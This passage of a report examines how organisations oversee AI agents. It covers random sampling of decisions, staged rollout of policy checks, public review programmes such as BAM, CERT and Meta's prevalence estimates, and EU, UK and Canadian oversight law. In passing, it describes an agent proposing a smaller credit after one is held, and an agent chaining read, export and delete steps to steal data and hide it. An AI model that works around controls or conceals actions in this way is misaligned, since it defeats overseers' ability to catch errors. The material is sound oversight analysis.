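| Clear the action | The upper end of the interval is below the rate at which a review pays for itself, and no error was severe |
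| Keep the warning | The interval includes either rate |

A single error can justify a hold whatever the counts show, if it reveals harm that nobody can reverse.

In the invented example, suppose the missing-parcel rule raises 1,000 of the 2,000 warnings each month. Over three months, staff review a random 600 of the 3,000 credits that triggered its warning and report 48 errors, or 8%. Because the errors are unevenly spread, the overall rate is not enough reason to leave the rule alone.

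| Type of claim (invented) | Warned | Reviewed | Errors | Reported rate (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's second claim in 90 days | 300 | 60 | 24 | 40% (29–53%) | Hold |
| First claim, carrier scans parcels at its depot | 1,200 | 240 | 1 | 0.4% (0.1–2.3%) | Clear |
| Other first claims | 1,500 | 300 | 23 | 7.7% (5.2–11.2%) | Keep the warning |

After allowing for missed errors, about half of the repeat claims are wrong. Allowing a repeat claim with a warning costs the retailer about $35 on average, and holding it for approval costs about $14. Each month, staff would approve or reject 100 repeat claims and review 100 of the remaining 500 warned credits, which is no more work than the 200 reviews they do now. They would stop about 40 wrong repeat credits before payment, instead of finding about eight afterwards, but about 50 honest customers would have to wait.

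If the retailer found these groups by searching through the results, it should write down the proposed split and check it against the next month's reviews before acting on these figures. Among 20 arbitrary ways of splitting the claims, one or two may look striking by chance. Staff also still sample the depot claims, at the lower rate for cleared credits, so the retailer can restore the warning if errors reappear.

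Warnings can also show that a rule is missing. When unknown actions repeatedly need review, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend expanding the policy to cover more types of action rather than removing the safeguard.

### Introducing a rule in stages

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest four stages for putting a policy check into use.

| Stage | What the check does |
|---|---|
| Observe | Logs actions without blocking any |
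| Shadow | Works out a decision for each action without enforcing it, while reviewers compare the decisions with existing practice |
| Selective enforcement | Enforces narrow rules for well-understood actions, and leaves ambiguous ones for review |
| Broad enforcement | Covers more actions, once the organisation understands the effects, the review load and how to handle incidents |

Permitting actions with a warning comes between the shadow stage and selective enforcement, much as Gatekeeper's users try "warn" before "deny". The follow-up reviews show whether the check's warnings were justified before those warnings start to delay anyone's work.

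Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose running old cases through the new policy before each promotion and listing every decision that changes, which they call a "decision diff". The retailer could do this with its stored records. Its new rule should move the 300 repeat claims from warned to held and the 1,200 depot claims from warned to cleared. If any other credit changes category, the rule contains a mistake. Old records keep their original policy version, so retiring a rule does not alter the history of decisions made under it.

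These stages are advice, and the researchers' benchmark did not test them. A replay also can't show how agents and customers will react to the new rule. An agent might propose a smaller credit after one is held, and a customer might complain about the wait. The retailer could find out by holding repeat claims from a random half of accounts for the first month and comparing the two halves. It could also use this comparison to measure the cost of delay instead of assuming $2.

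## Review programmes already in use and what the law requires

The retailer is invented, but governments and online platforms have long reviewed random samples of routine decisions. The table compares three such programmes.

| | US unemployment insurance | Medicare | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM) | Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) | Prevalence estimates |
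| What it samples | Weekly benefit payments and refused claims | Claims from hospitals, doctors and suppliers | Views of posts |
| Selection | Random, every week in every state | Stratified random, every year | Random, weighted towards likely violations for some rules |
| Sample size | About 24,000 payments and 24,000 refusals a year | Roughly 40,000 claims a year | Not published |
| Reviewers | State investigators | A contractor's medical reviewers | People who apply the company's rules |
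| Error rate | 12.65% of money overpaid, 0.50% underpaid (2025) | 7.32% of payments improper (2026) | 0.07–0.08% of views for bullying and harassment (early 2025) |
| Main weakness | Leaves out temporary emergency benefits | Counts missing paperwork as an error | The company marks its own work |

### Unemployment insurance: payments and refusals

US states run unemployment insurance under federal oversight. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the number of payments each state reviews a year at 360 for the ten smallest states and 480 for the others. Each state also reviews 150 refusals on each of three grounds: the claimant earned too little before losing the job, left the job for a disqualifying reason, or failed another condition.

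Because the rule sets a number of reviews instead of a percentage, a large state reviews a much smaller share of its payments than a small one but gets a similarly precise estimate. In the letter's specimen report, 383 reviewed payments give an overpayment rate of 11.6%, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. With a margin that wide, a single state could easily miss a modest change in its rate from one year to the next.

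Investigators reconstruct each decision from facts they verify with the claimant, employers and others. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, they fill in about 110 fields per case and record 15 of them twice, before and after the investigation. This separates what the agency knew when it decided from what investigators found out later. States should complete 95% of payment reviews and 85% of refusal reviews within 90 days.

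The form for payments records how the claimant applied, but has no field for whether software or an official approved the payment, so BAM can't show which of the two makes more mistakes. An organisation whose AI agents and staff make the same kind of decision should record whether an agent or a person made each one.

Few review programmes look at refusals as well as payments. Without such a review, a state learns of a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals or its own staff notice. BAM reports one rate for all wrongful refusals and an adjusted rate that leaves out those the agency had corrected, or an appeal had reversed, before the review was complete. The adjusted rate therefore shows how many wrongful refusals would have remained without the review. *Workers Denied* (2025), from the workers' advocacy group NELP, uses these data to examine how often states wrongly refuse benefits.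 The retailer could likewise review some of the credits its staff refused, since its error estimates cover only permitted credits and would miss honest customers who were turned away.

Reviews of refusals are weaker than reviews of payments. In the 2024 data, investigators did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of refusals, depending on the type of refusal, compared with 19% of payments. Investigators also examine only the reason the state gave for the refusal, so a claimant wrongly refused for leaving a job might still have been ineligible for another reason.

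BAM's payment sample consists of weekly payments, so someone who claims for 20 weeks is more likely to appear in it than someone who claims for two. This does not affect the estimate of money overpaid, but analysts need to adjust for it to describe claimants accurately. BAM leaves out temporary emergency benefits, so the published rate does not cover errors in them.

### When a warning does not count as an error

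BAM also has a close equivalent of an action permitted with a warning. Claimants usually have to look for work, but where state policy requires a formal warning before a refusal, a claimant who has not looked for work receives the warning and keeps the payment. BAM counts that payment as proper in its main overpayment rate. According to a footnote in the program letter, the rate would be higher if these payments counted as errors. The Department also defines a second rate that includes them.

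There is a case for counting the payment as correct, because the state followed its own rules and has no overpayment to recover. There is also a case for counting it as an error, because the claimant did not meet a condition for the benefit. If such payments count as correct, a state could lower its published error rate by issuing more warnings, even if no more people looked for work. An organisation that runs AI agents could lower its error rate in the same way if it treated every action permitted with a warning as correct because the policy allowed it. The Department's definitions make it possible to publish both rates, which lets readers see how much the error rate depends on the definition.

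Other changes in definition have affected the trend. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* gives overpayment rates of 10.81% for 2012, 8.82% for 2013 and 11.16% for 2014. The 2013 figure subtracts overpayments that states had recovered, so at least part of the dip comes from the calculation. From 2014, the rate excludes overpayments that were "technically proper" under state law. States are also hard to compare, because those with strict or complicated rules tend to have higher error rates, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *improper payments historical information*.

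More than 20 years of measurement have not brought down the error rate in unemployment insurance, which was 9.70% in 2004 and 12.65% in 2025, with a peak of 21.07% in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* explains that, under federal law, an agency fails to comply if any of its programmes reports an error rate of 10% or more. Unemployment insurance has been above that level in every year since 2014 except 2020. The rate might have been worse without the reviews, but publishing it, even with a legal threshold, has not been enough to fix the problem.

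### Medicare: errors and missing records

Medicare is the US health insurance programme for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. Software checks and pays most claims in traditional Medicare without anyone reading the patient's medical record. For claims in the CERT sample, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, asks the hospital, doctor or supplier to send the record within 45 days, according to its *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*. The review contractor then examines the claims using AI and a team of medical reviewers, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Serco Inc. to Support CERT Program Under $109M CMS Contract*.

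The latest estimate is that 7.32% of Medicare fee-for-service payments, or $33.96 billion, were improper, up from 6.55% the year before (Hospice News, *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B*, 2026). The claims date from July 2024 to June 2025, so they were between 17 and 28 months old when the figure came out in November 2026. That delay is acceptable for an annual estimate but far too long for reversing individual mistakes. The figure also can't show whether the measures CMS introduced in 2026, such as its freeze on enrolling new hospices, have worked, because the claims predate them.

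The separate rates for each type of claim show where errors are common and where they cost most. In the previous year's figures, 24.12% of payments for medical equipment were improper, compared with 3.15% of payments for most hospital stays. But the hospital errors added up to more money ($4.61 billion, compared with $2.27 billion for equipment) because Medicare spends much more on hospital care.

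CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that improper payments include underpayments and payments where there was too little information to judge, so the headline rate is not a measure of fraud or waste, though people often misread it as one. If a hospital gave the right treatment but sent an incomplete record, the whole payment can count as improper. Conversely, a fraudulent claim with convincing records could pass the review.

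CERT counts undecided cases as errors, which encourages people to keep good records. But anyone who wants to know how much money was wrongly paid needs confirmed errors and undecided cases reported separately.

### Do random samples find what targeted checks miss?

CMS also looks for suspicious activity directly, using more than 300 models that raise an alert when a provider's billing looks unusual. Investigators then examine the alerts. Analysts, not AI tools, make the final decisions on payments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Messick: CMS Fraud Prevention Yields $42B Annual Savings*. The $42 billion is an official's figure for annual savings from the agency's whole anti-fraud centre, which covers Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes.

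Reviewing the random sample probably finds many errors that such models would miss, because a missing signature or a wrong billing code does not make a provider's overall pattern look strange. Medical equipment has the highest error rate of the main claim types in the random sample. Yet ExecutiveGov's *GAO Recommends Changes to CMS Medicare Fraud Risk Process* (2026) reports that CMS, in its draft risk assessment, rated possible weaknesses in its screening of equipment suppliers below its threshold. This is only a hint that the models would miss such errors, because a properly screened supplier can still submit bad paperwork. A direct test would run the models on the claims in the random sample and count the errors they failed to flag.

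The evidence from unemployment insurance is a little stronger. States had already made every payment in the BAM sample, so their checks before payment had failed to stop the errors that investigators found. However, not every error was a new discovery, because investigators also record what the agency had done about each one beforehand, and in some cases it was already taking action.

Random reviews recover little money directly, because they can correct only the payments in the sample. The law therefore treats recovery as a separate task, and the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies must run recovery audits wherever these are cost-effective. A sample is more useful for showing where to look for errors. Ciolek (2026) reports in *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025* that the error rate for skilled nursing facilities fell from 17.2% to 11.8% in a year, but this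 does not show that the earlier findings caused the improvement.

These reviews cost a lot per case but little relative to the spending they check. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the CERT review contract at up to $109.9 million over seven years, or about $15.7 million a year. At roughly 40,000 claims a year, that is around $390 per claim, compared with $5 per credit in the invented refund example. But traditional Medicare spent nearly $481 billion on benefits in 2025, so the contract costs about $1 for every $30,000 of spending.

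The contract price does not include the burden on the people and organisations selected. Hospitals have to find and send records. In West Virginia, people who do not respond fully to a BAM audit can have their unemployment benefits interrupted, according to WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit*. A random draw selects people who have given no grounds for suspicion, so reviewers should ask as little of them as possible. The retailer can judge most credits from its stored records without contacting the customer.

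### Facebook: counting views

Meta estimates how often people see posts that break its rules. Software finds and removes most of the offending posts that Meta takes down, and people handle many of the harder cases. For the estimate, Meta samples views, and reviewers decide whether the post in each one broke a rule, so a post that a million people saw is much more likely to be included than one that ten people saw. Because the sample covers what people saw despite the automatic removals, it measures what those removals missed.

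For very rare violations, such as terrorist content, Meta publishes only an upper limit on prevalence. The retailer should likewise report only an upper limit on the error rate when a sample of cleared credits contains no errors.

The main dispute is over what the rate means. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the company's prevalence figures gave a misleading picture of harm, and that surveys of users showed far more of it. Both kinds of figure can be correct. Suppose someone sees 500 posts a week and 0.08% of views involve bullying. If those views are spread evenly, that person has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one bullying post in a week. The same amount of bullying therefore looks much smaller as a rate per view than as a rate per person. Neither rate measures how much harm a post does to the person it targets, who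 may be one viewer among thousands.

The estimate also depends on the rules in force. In January 2025, Meta relaxed some of its rules and reduced automated removal for less serious violations. Its report for the first quarter of 2025 showed about half as many mistaken removals in the United States, but bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and graphic violence from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in such posts in March, so the rule changes may not have caused it. Rates from before and after the change are also hard to compare, because posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations. Meta could compare them by asking reviewers to judge one sample under both sets of rules.

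### Legal duties in the EU, the UK and Canada

None of the main laws on automated decisions in these three places sets a sampling rate.

| Law | Records | Review of individual cases | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | People must be able to override the system, but need not review every case | Not required |
| UK data-protection law | Organisations must be able to show that they comply | Required on request for significant, solely automated decisions | Not required |
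| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Departments must document decisions | A person makes the final decision at the two higher impact levels | Scheduled monitoring, with no method or rate specified |

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that help decide who receives public benefits or who gets a job. An agent that approved unemployment claims would probably count as high-risk, while one that issued $80 store credits probably would not. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, the National Law Review reports. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

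Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The article does not prescribe a full set of fields for most systems, so a log could comply and still omit the evidence a reviewer would need. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

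Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The article does not specify a method, but random sampling would be a sensible one, particularly for errors that nobody reports. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The people overseeing it must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system.

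The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions, with effect from February 2026. A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

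A random sample can't replace these safeguards, because the person affected decides whether to ask for a review. If a computer stops someone's benefit, that person is entitled to human intervention even if the agency has already reviewed 10,000 other cases. Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI, decisions that officials approve may still count as solely automated if the officials routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

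Canada's directive applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department first assesses the system's likely impact on a four-level scale. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. In this report's terms, the department must hold the action at those higher levels. Departments must also monitor outcomes on a schedule and tell people how to challenge a decision.

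US insurance regulators also avoid setting a number. In *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* (Insurance Thought Leadership), Matthew Arthurs notes that their model bulletin calls for controls in proportion to the potential harm to consumers. He argues that there is no "regulatory magic number" for audits and should not be one.

### Does review after the event count as human oversight?

An organisation that permits actions with a warning may want to argue that its follow-up reviews satisfy a duty of human oversight. Even people who agree that agents need supervision disagree about this claim.

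*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a discussion forum hosted by the European Commission, argues for control over each action. Its example is an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each step looks harmless alone, but together they could serve to steal the data and hide the theft. The post therefore says that the system should decide whether to permit each consequential action, refuse it or send it to a person, and should record the reason. It adds that neither a log nobody reads nor a review queue that flags everything is effective oversight.

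Remy Wehrung replied that bank regulators rely on clear responsibility, auditable records and the ability to trace what happened afterwards, rather than watching every keystroke. Wehrung also questioned why anyone would give an agent permission to read, export and delete the same data. In Wehrung's view, requiring prior authorisation for everything would remove much of the benefit of using agents.

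Henri Sirkkavaara, who defended the post, replied that banks do score every transaction as it happens and send a small share to people for review. This is a good reply to the banking comparison, but it also narrows the disagreement, because he wants an automated check on every action and human review of the doubtful ones, not human approval of everything. Both men write as individuals, not for the Commission. The post also promotes Vaara, an open-source tool for this kind of control.

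The wording of the AI Act partly supports Wehrung's side. For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It contains no similar rule for other high-risk systems, which suggests lawmakers did not intend people to approve every output. The power to "reverse" an output also implies that some human intervention can come afterwards.

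But the article also requires oversight while the system is in use, including the ability to stop it. A team that reviews a sample of last month's decisions and can't interrupt the agent would struggle to meet that requirement. Later review also can't undo the leak of a medical record. The argument for review after the event is therefore much stronger when reviewers can act while an action can still be undone and someone can stop the agent at any time.

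It also matters whether the duty is to keep the whole system safe or to protect each person it affects. Arthurs describes an insurer whose AI goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. If the team reviews 100 decisions a week, its sampling rate falls from 10% to 2%. The team can still estimate the error rate about as precisely as before, and so can tell whether the system as a whole is working. But a reviewer is now only a fifth as likely to see any one customer's wrong decision.

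Sampling gives that customer little protection, and the insurer would also need a reliable way for people to complain and get a decision corrected. Arthurs similarly distinguishes sampling decisions from governing them, although he promotes his own method of governance. He would have the insurer first decide which decisions AI may make and who is responsible for them, and then how many to audit.

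Under Canada's directive, follow-up review isn't enough at the two higher levels, because a person has to make the decision. In the UK, a solely automated decision still counts as solely automated if a person reviews it later, though that review can provide the human intervention that someone asks for. It is less certain whether follow-up review is enough under the AI Act. The postponed duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no organisation has yet had to show a court that its follow-up reviews comply with them.
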